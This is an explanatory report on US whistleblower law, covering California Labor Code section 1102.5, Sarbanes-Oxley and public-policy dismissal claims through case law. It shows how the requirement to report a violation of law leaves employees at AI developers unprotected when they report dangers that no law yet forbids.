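# Why whistleblower statutes require a reported violation of law

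## How whistleblower protection works and what a report must be about

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing, usually by their employer. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or any other punishment for making the report, but they cover only some reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report is protected depends on what it says and who receives it. Many American laws, including section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protect a report only if it concerns conduct that the worker reasonably believes breaks a law, rule or regulation. This condition is called the legality requirement. Where it applies, an employer may fire someone for reporting a danger that is serious but legal, unless another law forbids it.

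### Employment at will

In most countries an employer needs a reason to dismiss someone, but in the United States an employer usually does not. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), employment is presumed to be "at will" in every state except Montana. This means the employer may end it at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the worker may leave just as freely. The employer may also cut pay without notice.

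The at-will rule dates from the second half of the nineteenth century. Muhl (2001), in *The employment-at-will doctrine*, explains that courts long regarded employer and worker as equals in bargaining, so an employer could dismiss a worker with no fixed term as freely as the worker could quit. Judges later came to doubt that the two sides were equal. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court pointed out that large corporations were turning their employees into specialists, whose skills were harder to sell elsewhere, and that this weakened their bargaining position.

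The at-will rule survived, with exceptions. Unions negotiated contracts that required just cause for dismissal. Judges began making exceptions in the late 1950s, and Congress followed in the 1960s with laws against discrimination. Whistleblower laws are another exception. Suppose a clerk in a furniture shop keeps telling the manager that a popular bunk bed wobbles, and the manager gets annoyed and fires the clerk. Under the at-will rule alone, the clerk has no claim, even if the bed does wobble and the manager admits the motive, because unfairness does not make a dismissal illegal. The clerk has to find a law that forbids dismissal for this reason and show that the report fits its wording.

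The usual case for whistleblower protection laws starts with an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), uses this as its core example. If the employer could fire that person, others would keep quiet, so the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies some interference with freedom of contract.

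Whistleblower protection in the United States comes from federal statutes for particular sectors and subjects, state statutes of varying breadth, and claims that judges have created, rather than from a single law. A worker whom none of these covers falls under the at-will rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) includes two statutes on asbestos alone. Members of Congress still propose protections sector by sector. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a bill that three House members introduced in October 2026 for workers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission.

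### The parts of a retaliation claim

*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, is a good guide to what a worker has to prove. Justice Kruger's opinion recounts the allegations of Lawson, a paint salesman. He said his supervisor ordered him to mistint slow-selling PPG paint, which means mixing it to a shade the customer had not ordered. The retailer, Lowe's, would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG would avoid buying back unsold stock. Lawson filed two anonymous complaints with PPG's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, PPG fired Lawson, citing his performance.

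A claim like this one breaks down into six questions:

1. Does the law cover this worker?
2. Is the report about a subject that the law accepts?
3. Did the worker reasonably believe that the facts were of that kind?
4. Did the report go to a recipient whom the law accepts?
5. Did the employer punish the worker?
6. Did the report contribute to the punishment?

The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction for such claims, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), requires the worker to prove each element.

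It is often easy to tell whom a statute covers. Lawson was PPG's employee, and California's statute covers employees of private and public employers. Other statutes differ in whom they cover. The federal antitrust statute extends to contractors, subcontractors and agents. Section 1553 of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the economic stimulus law of 2009, covers only employees of non-federal employers that received stimulus money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that wider coverage may strengthen accountability, but companies may need new reporting channels for people who are not on their staff.

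The topic here is the second question on the list, what the report is about. The question about belief makes this requirement less strict, because a worker does not have to prove that the employer broke the law or wasted the money, only that there were reasonable grounds for thinking so. California's phrase is "reasonable cause to believe", and section 1553 has "reasonably believes."

Protection also depends on whom the worker told. A workplace notice at CSUDH, a campus of California State University, lists the recipients covered by California law: a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the worker, another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and a public body that is holding an inquiry. Neither this list nor the one in section 1553 includes newspapers, though section 1553 does include members of Congress, inspectors general and grand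 juries. A 1980 asbestos statute is unusual in protecting school employees who take their information to the public.

In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, the California Supreme Court considered whether telling an employer something it already knew could count as "disclosing" it (Liu, 2023). According to Proskauer's (2023) summary, a bartender complained that the nightclub had not paid her for three shifts, and the owner threatened to report her to the immigration authorities, fired her and told her never to return. The court held that her complaint could support a claim even if the nightclub already knew about the unpaid wages.

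The nightclub owner's response would count as retaliation under almost any law. Statutes tend to define retaliation broadly. The Anti-Money Laundering Act, for example, forbids employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a whistleblower. California's public-policy claim, a lawsuit that judges created for dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy of the state, is narrower on this point. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025) requires the worker to prove a discharge.

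Causation is harder to prove, since employers rarely admit that they punished a worker for reporting and can often cite another reason. PPG could cite Lawson's performance record. The California Supreme Court had to decide how to weigh such a reason. Under an older test, which the US Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* in 1973, the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason, and the worker must then show that it is a pretext. The California court chose a rule more favorable to workers, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains. The worker must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

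Section 1553 follows the same pattern and also lets a worker rely on circumstantial evidence, for instance that the official who ordered the punishment knew about the report, or that the punishment came soon after it. None of this helps a worker who reported something the statute does not cover.

### What a report can be about

Section 1553 also lists five subjects that a report can be about: gross mismanagement of a contract or grant, gross waste of funds, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, abuse of authority, or a violation of law, rule or regulation. Any one of them is enough, so someone who reports a gross waste of stimulus money does not have to argue that the waste was illegal. Many other laws concentrate on violations of the law, as Bommasani and colleagues note.

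Apart from abuse of authority, which appears mainly in laws about public bodies and public money, a report can have four distinct kinds of subject. The familiar one is a breach of law. The bartender's complaint is an everyday example, because she said the nightclub had not paid her wages for three shifts, and the law entitled her to them.

Gross mismanagement and gross waste involve running an organization very badly, whether or not anyone breaks a law. If a town buys a new boiler for its library, leaves it in the crate for three winters and rents heaters at greater expense, it may not be violating any statute. A bookkeeper who reported this would be reporting waste, and the dispute would be over whether the waste was bad enough to count as gross.

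Danger to the public is a separate ground for protection. The asbestos statute of 1980 covers information about "any asbestos problem" in the school buildings of an agency that receives money under the act. A caretaker who tells parents that insulation is flaking from a classroom ceiling does not have to say that the school has broken a rule. More general laws usually require the danger to be "substantial and specific," so a vague sense that something is unsafe is not enough.

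The remaining kind, conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, comes from European Union law. Suppose a regulation requires safety inspections at any nursery with more than twenty children, and the owner of a nursery with forty children registers it as two nurseries of twenty at the same address. The paperwork is in order and neither nursery exceeds the limit, so no inspector comes. An employee who reports this may be unable to name a provision the owner has violated, but can explain how the arrangement defeats the regulation's purpose.

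One act can belong to several of these kinds at once. A locked fire exit in a movie theater endangers the public and, almost everywhere, violates the fire code, so an usher who reports it can meet a requirement to report a violation of law without knowing the requirement exists. Where there are few rules, an act can be dangerous without being illegal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an AI company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The release may be plainly risky but violate no existing law.

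### A mistaken belief and no belief

The "reasonable belief" standard does not solve this problem, although it protects workers even when they are wrong in significant ways. For example, in *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, which a California appeals court decided in December 2025, Manuel Contreras had found that coworkers with similar duties earned more than he did, and he thought this violated the state's Equal Pay Act. The act forbids only pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras did not believe that his had anything to do with those. So even on the facts as he saw them, the company had not violated the act.

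Plaintiff Magazine's *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers* (2026) describes what led Contreras to make the mistake. A deputy labor commissioner had told him that the company might have violated the law. The commissioner's office also published a Q&A page about the act, and more than half of the questions did not mention sex, race or ethnicity. Contreras complained to his supervisors, and the company fired him.

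A jury found for him. The trial judge then threw out the verdict on the whistleblower claim, ruling that a misunderstanding of the law could not support it, but the appeals court reinstated it. The court said that the test is objective and that a jury should generally decide whether a worker's belief passes it. Experienced judges would have read the commissioner's page correctly, but someone with no legal training could easily have misread it as Contreras did. A reasonable belief can therefore rest on a mistake of law. It can also rest on a mistake of fact, which is more common, as when a payroll clerk reports missing pension payments that had in fact gone into another account.

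The court kept the legality requirement, however. The law firm Manatt's note on the case, *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*, identifies two limits in the opinion. Workers are not protected if they do not believe that the employer broke a law, or if the law they believe it broke does not exist. The second limit is narrower than it sounds, because the Equal Pay Act never contained the rule Contreras had in mind. He had misread a real statute, and an official had partly agreed with him.

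Excluding workers who do not believe the law was broken matters much more. For example, two technicians at a company that makes a garden spray might both see tests in which the vapor made people ill, and both tell the head of the company. One reasonably but wrongly believes that a pesticide law bans the spray, because an inspector said it probably did. The other has read the law closely and knows that it does not cover the spray. Section 1102.5 protects the first technician but not the second, even though both have the same evidence of the same danger.

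*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

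## How California's Labor Code and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tie protection to a breach

Most companies that develop frontier AI models are headquartered in California, and LawAI calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing whistleblower law for their employees. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers fewer workers and fewer kinds of report, but it can protect employees who report that their company misled investors about safety. Both statutes require a reported violation of law, but they differ in which laws count.

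### The wording of section 1102.5

The main provision of California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024), subdivision (b), bars an employer from retaliating against an employee for "disclosing information" to a permitted recipient if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of law.

"Information" is a broad term, so a worker does not have to file a formal complaint or accuse anyone. In the nightclub case, Liu found from the section's history that legislators had used "report," "inform" and "complain" interchangeably for the disclosures they wanted to protect. The subdivision also covers workers who have not reported anything but whose employer believes they have or might. It applies even if reporting is part of the worker's job, which matters to safety testers because companies pay them to find problems.

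Under an exception in subdivision (g), an employer may still act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secret information, which could easily include an AI company's internal test results. LawAI explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has since 2016 given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends an agency a secret test result because it is alarming, without suspecting a violation, therefore does not get the immunity.

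"Reasonable cause to believe" is slightly odd wording, because a person can have good cause to believe something without believing it. After *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore pointed out that the outcome of a case may depend on whether the worker needs a reasonable belief or only reasonable cause for one. Vatalaro, who had complained about having to do low-level work, lost because the county proved that it would have acted against her anyway. A year later, Liu read the section as requiring an actual belief, as the court in *Contreras* later did. The California Supreme Court did not need this point to decide the bartender's case, but lower courts are unlikely to ignore it.

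Under the section, the worker must believe that the conduct violated a state or federal statute, or that it broke or did not comply with a "local, state, or federal rule or regulation." City rules and federal agency regulations therefore count. The section does not list danger, waste, bad management or breaches of a company's own safety policy. Courts still disagree about which official documents are "rules," as discussed later in this report.

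The list can leave people who raise safety concerns unprotected. Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers* describes *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District*, a 2005 appeals court decision involving disclosures about the need for more staff for safety. The court held that these disclosures were not whistleblowing under the section because they did not concern legal violations. Liu reads the belief clause as also excluding complaints that involve only disagreements over policy choices, discretionary decisions or relations between colleagues.

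Even the parts of the section that deal with other matters assume a breach. The clause on coworkers who may receive a report refers to their authority to investigate, discover or correct "the violation or noncompliance." Subdivision (a) forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent disclosures, but only disclosures of information that the employee has reasonable cause to think reveals a violation. If a company forbids its staff to tell a regulator about a danger that breaks no law, it does not violate subdivision (a).

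### How the section changed and what stayed the same

California's legislature passed the section in 1984 to protect employees who reported crimes or other violations of law at their workplace. At first it covered only reports to a government or law enforcement agency. Liu traces the later changes.

In 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the legislature extended the section to workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity and to those who had blown the whistle in an earlier job. It added a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for corporations and limited liability companies. It also confirmed that public employees who report to their own agency have reported to the government.

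Private employees who reported violations only to their employer had to wait another ten years, until 2013, for protection. One of the bills that made the change dealt mainly with procedure before the State Personnel Board, which hears complaints from state employees. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 496* (2013), that bill extended the Labor Code's protections to cover internal reports, workers whom the employer merely suspects of reporting, and reports of violations of local rules.

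The latest amendment took effect in January 2024. The penalty, which used to go to the government, now goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation.

These amendments gave workers more people to tell, more kinds of law to invoke and more money if they win. None of them extended protection to reports about anything other than illegality. When the legislature opened the section to internal reports in 2013, it again required workers to have reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

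This did not change in 2026 either. In February, the bill AB 2027 proposed what BillTrack50 (2026) describes as a nonsubstantive change to the section. Its sponsors later replaced the text with a proposal for a different part of the Labor Code, and a committee held the bill in May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026). The California Labor Code's *§ 1102.5* (2026) still lists the 2023 act as its latest amendment.

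### How precisely a worker must identify the law

Most people who see something wrong at work could not name the statute it violates. The main California decision on whether they have to name it to be protected is *Ross v. County of Riverside*, in which the worker was a prosecutor.

Christopher Ross, a deputy district attorney, took over a murder case from a colleague who thought that the defendant was innocent and that his confession was coerced. In *Ross v. Cnty. of Riverside*, McConnell (2019) recounts that Ross told his superiors several times that the office could not prove its case and recommended dropping it. DNA tests then pointed to the defendant's innocence, and a second set of results did so more strongly. The assistant district attorney told Ross not to give those results to the defense, and seemed upset to learn that he already had. Investigators later found recordings of jail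 phone calls in which the defendant's roommate admitted to the killing.

Ross believed the office was violating the defendant's right to due process by prosecuting him maliciously, but he never told his superiors that he thought they were breaking the law. The trial court ruled for the county without a trial, and the appeals court reversed on the whistleblower claim. The appeals court held that section 1102.5 does not require an employee to state expressly that the employer is violating a particular state or federal law, according to Beverly Hills Employment Law's *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019).

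It makes sense not to require workers to cite a law when they report, because they usually report facts, and the employer can look up the law. But the worker will need to identify a law later, in court. Federal trial courts in California have required workers to point to "some legal foundation" for their suspicion, meaning a statute, rule or regulation that the conduct might have violated. Plaintiff Magazine reports that the appeals court in the Contreras case used the same phrase and found that the Equal Pay Act was a sufficient foundation, even though Contreras had misread it.

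An employee can tell a manager that a valve is leaking without mentioning the law, but if the company fires the employee, the employee must cite in the lawsuit a law against leaking valves or something close to it. The employee must also have believed, at the time of the report, that the leak was illegal. Finding a suitable regulation later does not make up for the lack of that belief. It is therefore wise for workers to write down at the time why they think something is illegal, even though *Ross* does not require it.

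### Refusing an order under subdivision (c)

Subdivision (c) protects workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but a reasonable, mistaken belief that the activity is illegal is not enough. The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019).

Patrick Nejadian ran a county program that approved septic systems. After a wildfire destroyed homes, the county wanted to let the owners rebuild without bringing their old septic systems up to current standards. Nejadian thought this violated "the Code." He testified that the director told him to disregard some of its requirements and approve a contractor's requests, and that he refused. A jury awarded him almost $300,000. The California Court of Appeal reversed the verdict and ordered judgment for the county.

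Subdivision (b) has the phrase "reasonable cause to believe," whereas subdivision (c) covers refusal to participate in an activity that "would result in" a violation. The court concluded from this difference that subdivision (c) requires a real violation. A worker must therefore name both the specific activity and the specific law. The judge must decide that the activity would break that law before the jury considers whether the employer punished the worker for refusing.

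Nejadian had no adequate answer to the judge's question. He had mostly spoken of "the Code" in general, and the state plumbing code allowed officials to make exceptions for buildings destroyed by fire. His lawyer also argued that one approval violated the county's guidelines for rebuilding after fires, but the court held that guidelines are not statutes, rules or regulations. The Judicial Council of California has since added the requirement of an actual violation to its official guidance on jury instructions.

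The court relied on the text and gave no policy reason for treating refusal more strictly. A fairly obvious reason is that a refusal stops work that may be legal, while a report informs employers and leaves the decision to them.

An inspector at a toy factory might reasonably but wrongly think that the law requires another flammability test before a shipment. If the inspector is fired for telling the manager that shipping now would be illegal, subdivision (b) applies. If the inspector says nothing about the law and is fired for refusing to sign the shipping form, subdivision (c) gives no protection, because the shipment was legal. An inspector who gives the warning and also refuses to sign will probably have to argue about which of the two the company objected to.

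### The six categories in Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, in response to the same scandals that led California to amend its law a year later. The whistleblower provision, 18 U.S.C. 1514A, has a list of its own. An employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is one of the following:

1. mail fraud
2. wire fraud, which means fraud by phone, internet or broadcast
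3. bank fraud
4. securities fraud
5. a violation of any rule or regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets
6. a violation of any federal law relating to fraud against shareholders

The leading decision on how to read this list is *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011), from the U.S. Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board. Workers bring these claims to the department first, and the board decides appeals within it.

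One dispute in the case was whether the words "relating to fraud against shareholders" apply to the whole list or only to the last item. If they covered the whole list, an employee who reported that the company was cheating its customers by email would also have to show a connection to shareholders. The board held that they apply only to the last item, because a limiting phrase normally attaches to the words just before it and the statutes on mail, wire and bank fraud are not limited to frauds on shareholders. It cited another case against Parexel, in which a court had treated the use of an illegally obtained database to solicit business as wire fraud, regardless of the effect on investors. A violation of an SEC rule might not involve fraud at all.

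The Sarbanes-Oxley list is still much shorter than California's and does not include safety statutes. In *Livingston v. Wyeth*, a drug company employee complained that his employer had failed to properly carry out training required by the Food and Drug Administration. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that the act did not protect him. Section 1102.5 would have suited a complaint like his better, since it covers reports of violations of any federal regulation.

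This part of Sarbanes-Oxley also covers reports to fewer recipients than section 1102.5 does. An employee may report to a federal agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or other person at the company with power to investigate. A report to a California agency meets section 1102.5 but not this part of Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Sylvester v. Parexel and the end of "definitively and specifically"

Parexel tests drugs for pharmaceutical companies. According to the complaints in the case, whose facts the board accepted as true at that stage, a research nurse named Theresa Neuschafer noticed in 2006 that four patients' charts lacked the times of their neurocognitive tests. When she pointed this out, a coworker wrote in the current time instead of the time of the tests. Neuschafer and her colleague Kathy Sylvester both reported the false entries, and a manager told Neuschafer that they were "no big deal."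 Parexel fired Sylvester for not being "a team player," and later fired Neuschafer because her personality did not fit in.

Neither woman had mentioned fraud, securities or shareholders when she complained. But Parexel had been telling its shareholders that it strictly followed the official standards for clinical trials, and the study was a major source of revenue. An administrative law judge dismissed both claims in 2007, partly because the women's reports did not "definitively and specifically" relate to any of the six categories.

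The Energy Reorganization Act lists several protected activities, then adds a vague catch-all for any other action that carries out the purposes of the act. Courts narrowed the catch-all by requiring that the worker's action implicate nuclear safety "definitively and specifically." In *Platone v. FLYi* (2006), the Administrative Review Board applied the same phrase to Sarbanes-Oxley. Federal appeals courts then adopted it, and Littler's *Reconstituted ARB Expanding Sarbanes Oxley Whistleblower Protections* lists decisions from three of them.

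In *Sylvester*, the U.S. Department of Labor Administrative Review Board decided that this was a mistake. Sarbanes-Oxley has no comparable catch-all, because Congress listed the laws it meant. The test also conflicted with the words "reasonably believes," since a worker could hold a reasonable belief without describing the facts definitively. The board therefore sent the case back for a proper review of the evidence.

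An investor suing for securities fraud may have to prove that the false statement was important, that the company made it knowingly, that people relied on it and that they lost money. Some courts had required whistleblowers to at least approximate these elements. The board also held that a worker can have a reasonable belief without alleging any of them, although a trivial complaint might still fail. The worker must have actually believed that there was a violation, and the belief must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience. A mistake about securities law that is reasonable for a nurse may therefore be unreasonable for a securities lawyer. California's court reached a similar result for Contreras, who had a tenth-grade education, according to the National Law Review.

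Two of the board's judges thought the majority should have gone further. They read the opinion as rejecting how the judge below used the "definitively and specifically" test without settling whether the test still applied in some form. They would have treated those words only as factors to weigh with the other evidence.

Federal courts did not have to follow the board, and at first some didn't. *No Longer Black and White* (2013), a blog post, presented the early rulings as encouraging for employers. The same year, however, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit accepted the board's approach in *Wiest v. Lynch*. The Second Circuit also gave up the "definitively and specifically" test in *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), but the worker still lost. Nielsen had complained that fire safety designs were being approved without proper review, and the court held that it was not reasonable to see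 this as a fraud on shareholders. So a worker no longer needs to use the right words, but the safety problem must still have a believable connection to one of the six categories.

### A skipped safety test under both laws

Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies that have a class of securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, and to their contractors and agents. Congress amended it in 2010 to include subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent's accounts. Among frontier developers, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have publicly traded shares, so the act covers their employees. Employees of a privately held developer generally gain this protection only when their company registers securities or must start filing reports, as it would if it listed its shares. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two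 whistleblower lawyers, stresses that the act can help employees of public companies with AI products only if their disclosure involves a kind of violation that the act lists.

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer in California plans to test whether its new model can help people make biological weapons. The company falls behind schedule and releases the model without running the test. An engineer finds out and tells her manager, and the company fires her for it.

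If the company never told anyone outside about the test it skipped, Sarbanes-Oxley almost certainly does not protect the engineer, because she has no reason to think that the company deceived investors or broke an SEC rule. If a statute such as SB 53, or a regulation, required the test, section 1102.5 would cover her report. Sarbanes-Oxley still would not, because a breach of a safety law is not enough. If the test was only part of an internal plan, skipping it broke no law, and section 1102.5 does not protect her either. LawAI gives an even more worrying example, in which a company runs such a test, finds that the model would be extremely effective at helping someone make bioweapons, and releases it anyway. An employee who reported this would also fall outside section 1102.5, unless the release violated some law.

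Now suppose the company had told investors that it completed the test. The engineer knows this and thinks the company lied. Under the approach in *Sylvester*, she only has to tell her manager that the test never happened. She doesn't have to use the word "fraud" or prove that any investor relied on the statement. Her case is stronger if the model matters a lot to the company's revenue, as the drug study did at Parexel. It is weaker if the test was minor, because a court could find too little connection to fraud, as in *Nielsen*. If she learned about the statement only after losing her job, she would have a serious problem, because she could not have believed it was fraudulent when she made her report.

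The same belief would qualify under section 1102.5, because securities fraud violates a federal statute. Federal law against securities fraud also applies when a private company sells shares, so an engineer at a privately held developer who reasonably believed that the company had lied to its investors could use the California law even though Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover her employer.

An untested model is just as dangerous whether or not its developer has said anything to investors. But employees have fewer violations to report, and so less protection, when the developer says nothing about its testing than when it makes false statements about it.

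## Dismissal claims based on public policy and the need for a statute behind them

Section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley each limit the kinds of law a report can be about. Judges created the public-policy claim without such limits and could have extended it to any report that helps the public. But nearly every court that allows the claim looks for an official text that already states the policy. In California, that text must be a constitution, a statute or a regulation based on a statute. Someone who warned of a danger that no law addresses will usually lose this claim too.

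### Perjury and unsafe pipe

The claim goes back to a 1959 California appeals court decision, *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters*. Petermann worked for the union and said it had fired him for refusing to lie under oath to a committee of the state legislature. The court let him sue because the law against perjury would be much weaker if employers could fire people for obeying it. Courts had long refused to enforce contracts with illegal purposes. Justice Arabian wrote in the Supreme Court of California's *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992) that it was a short step from that rule to refusing to allow dismissals that violate fundamental public policy.

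Petermann's employer had told him to commit a crime. It is harder to decide what the law should do for an employee who warns of a danger. The best-known early case is the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974). George Geary had sold steel pipe to the oil and gas industry for fourteen years. He believed that the company had not properly tested a new high-pressure casing and that it would endanger anyone who used it. When his superiors told him to follow directions, he agreed, but he kept objecting and went to a vice president. By his account, the company then re-evaluated the casing, withdrew it from the market and fired him without notice. The company disputed this and offered to prove that the product had sold for years without incident. But the trial court had dismissed the suit before hearing evidence, so the judges had to assume that Geary's account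 was true.

Geary still lost, by four votes to three. Justice Pomeroy's majority opinion stressed that he was a salesman with no expert qualifications and no responsibility for judging safety. His intentions were good, but most dismissed employees could claim the same. The majority thought he had probably "made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads, and that the company was entitled to keep order. It worried most that allowing such suits would make employers afraid to use their judgment about whom to keep. The majority left open a possible claim where a dismissal violated a "clear mandate of public policy," as in the perjury case, but it saw no such mandate here.

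Justice Roberts's dissent is persuasive. Under the general law of agency, employees must pass on information that their employer would want to have, so U.S. Steel, which fired Geary for speaking up about the pipe, could also have fired him for keeping quiet. Roberts also thought the public policy was easy to find. Pennsylvania's courts already made sellers of defective products compensate the people they injured, and a society that compensates injuries surely wants to prevent them. Employers would still be free to fire people for good cause. Telling good claims from bad ones is difficult, but, as Roberts pointed out, courts do it every day.

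The majority replied that Geary had gone beyond any duty to inform his employer when he took the matter to a vice president. It also dismissed as speculation his argument that selling the pipe might have exposed the company to liability, particularly since the company had withdrawn the pipe. This reasoning is odd because, on the facts the court had to assume, the company withdrew the pipe at Geary's insistence, so the success of his warning counted against him.

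### The doctor who objected to saccharin

Grace Pierce had the expertise that Geary lacked. She was a physician who directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhea drug, for infants, children and the elderly. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety scientists disputed. The whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then, apparently at the marketing division's request, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead. She said that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned because she believed the company was demoting her.

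In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed that Pierce had lost her job because of the dispute. It held that employees in New Jersey can sue over a dismissal "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy," which could come from legislation, administrative rules and decisions, court decisions and, in certain instances, a professional code of ethics. A code that served only the profession's interests, or a regulation on technical matters, probably would not qualify.

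The court then ruled against Pierce, six to one. Ortho could not test the drug on people without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it had not yet applied, so further work on the formula could not have hurt anyone. The oath's general promise to do no harm did not specifically forbid such work. Pierce had also testified that she did not know whether the formula was unsafe, only that it was controversial. The majority feared "chaos" if a single doctor could decide, as a matter of conscience, whether a research project continued.

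Justice Pashman, the lone dissenter, agreed with the new rule but thought the court had applied it unfairly. Pierce had prepared her case before the rule existed, but the court faulted her for not citing the kind of document the rule required. Pashman identified several that were available, including the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which told doctors to abstain from research on people unless they were satisfied that the hazards were predictable. He also cited the American Medical Association's guidelines, the Nuremberg Code and a New Jersey statute under which doctors could lose their licenses for gross malpractice that endangered life.

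Pashman also thought the fear of chaos was misplaced. Pierce wanted only to keep her job after refusing to take part, not to veto the drug, and the company had reassigned her and carried on. The court also could not count on the FDA to catch the problem, since the agency might never learn that a safer version was possible. Pashman asked whether Pierce should have waited until the first infant was in front of her, ready to be given a drug with 44 times the concentration of saccharin allowed in soda.

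The majority reasonably pointed out that the codes Pashman quoted were about experiments on people, which had not begun. But it had no good answer to his complaint about procedure, since a trial would have let Pierce try to show that one of the codes forbade what Ortho had asked of her.

### How California narrowed the claim

California's highest court accepted the claim in the same year, in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* Tameny said the oil company had fired him for refusing to join an illegal scheme to fix retail prices. The court held that an employer has no authority to demand that an employee commit a crime, and that an employee fired for refusing can seek punitive damages as well as compensation. California lawyers still call these suits *Tameny* claims. But the court did not decide where the public policy behind such a claim had to come from.

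In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), the court limited the claim to policies that protect the public. Daniel Foley lost his job after telling a vice president that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer, Bank of America. The court held that his report served only the company's private interest. It asked whether the employer and employee could lawfully have agreed to the opposite. They could have agreed that Foley would not pass on damaging information about a colleague's background, whereas a contract requiring Tameny to violate the antitrust laws on request would have been void.

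A worker's dismissal claim must rest on a policy that is both official and public. This requirement can exclude reports of illegal conduct, such as embezzlement, as well as reports of lawful conduct.

In *Gantt*, the court added the requirement of an official text. Vincent Gantt, a sales manager at Sentry Insurance, backed a coworker's complaint of sexual harassment. When a state agency investigated, he felt the company's lawyer was pressing him to change his story, and he arranged to meet the investigator in secret. Less than two months after his official interview, Sentry demoted him, and he soon left for another job. A jury awarded him $1.34 million, finding that the company had in effect forced him out for refusing to lie or withhold testimony.

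The Supreme Court of California upheld the award. A state statute made it a crime to interfere with such an investigation, and that was enough to decide the case. But the court also answered a broader question it had asked both sides to address. It concluded that a public policy must be "tethered to" a constitutional or statutory provision, because otherwise judges might mistake their own preferences for public policy. Employers also need to know what the law forbids, and the court thought it fair to expect them to know the fundamental policies in constitutions and statutes. It observed that successful claims generally involved employees who had refused to violate a statute, performed a statutory duty, exercised a statutory right or reported a statutory violation.

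Justice Kennard agreed that Gantt should win but objected to the new rule, because no one in the case had relied on a policy from outside the statutes and the court had no reason to rule on one. She also argued that employers can look up court decisions and professional codes as easily as statutes. In 1944 the same court had forbidden a union to discriminate by race, relying on judge-made law and a federal executive order. Her criticism of the notice argument seems right, since a precise code of ethics gives an employer better warning than a vague statute does. The concern about judges making policy is harder to dismiss, because someone has to decide which codes count.

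The rule in *Gantt* lasted six years in its strict form, until the Supreme Court of California extended it to regulations in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998). Richard Green inspected aircraft parts at a company that supplied Boeing. He told his supervisors and the company's president that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. When the company closed its night shift, citing a drop in orders, it dismissed him but kept several other night inspectors, some of them less experienced. Section 1102.5 did not yet cover internal reports like his.

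Ralee argued that no statute or constitutional provision prohibited what Green had described. The court relied on Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations, which required aircraft manufacturers to have inspection systems that also covered their suppliers' parts. Congress had told the agency to write rules for safe aircraft, so the policy came from the legislature even though the agency wrote the details. The court warned that only regulations that implement an important public policy could support a dismissal claim.

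The regulation, however, applied to manufacturers such as Boeing, and Ralee was only a supplier. The court acknowledged that Ralee might not have broken the regulation. It still let Green's claim proceed, because shipping defective parts to a manufacturer would violate the policy behind the rule, and because an employee needs only "reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity. A public-policy claim can therefore cover conduct slightly beyond what a rule forbids, as long as there is a closely related rule.

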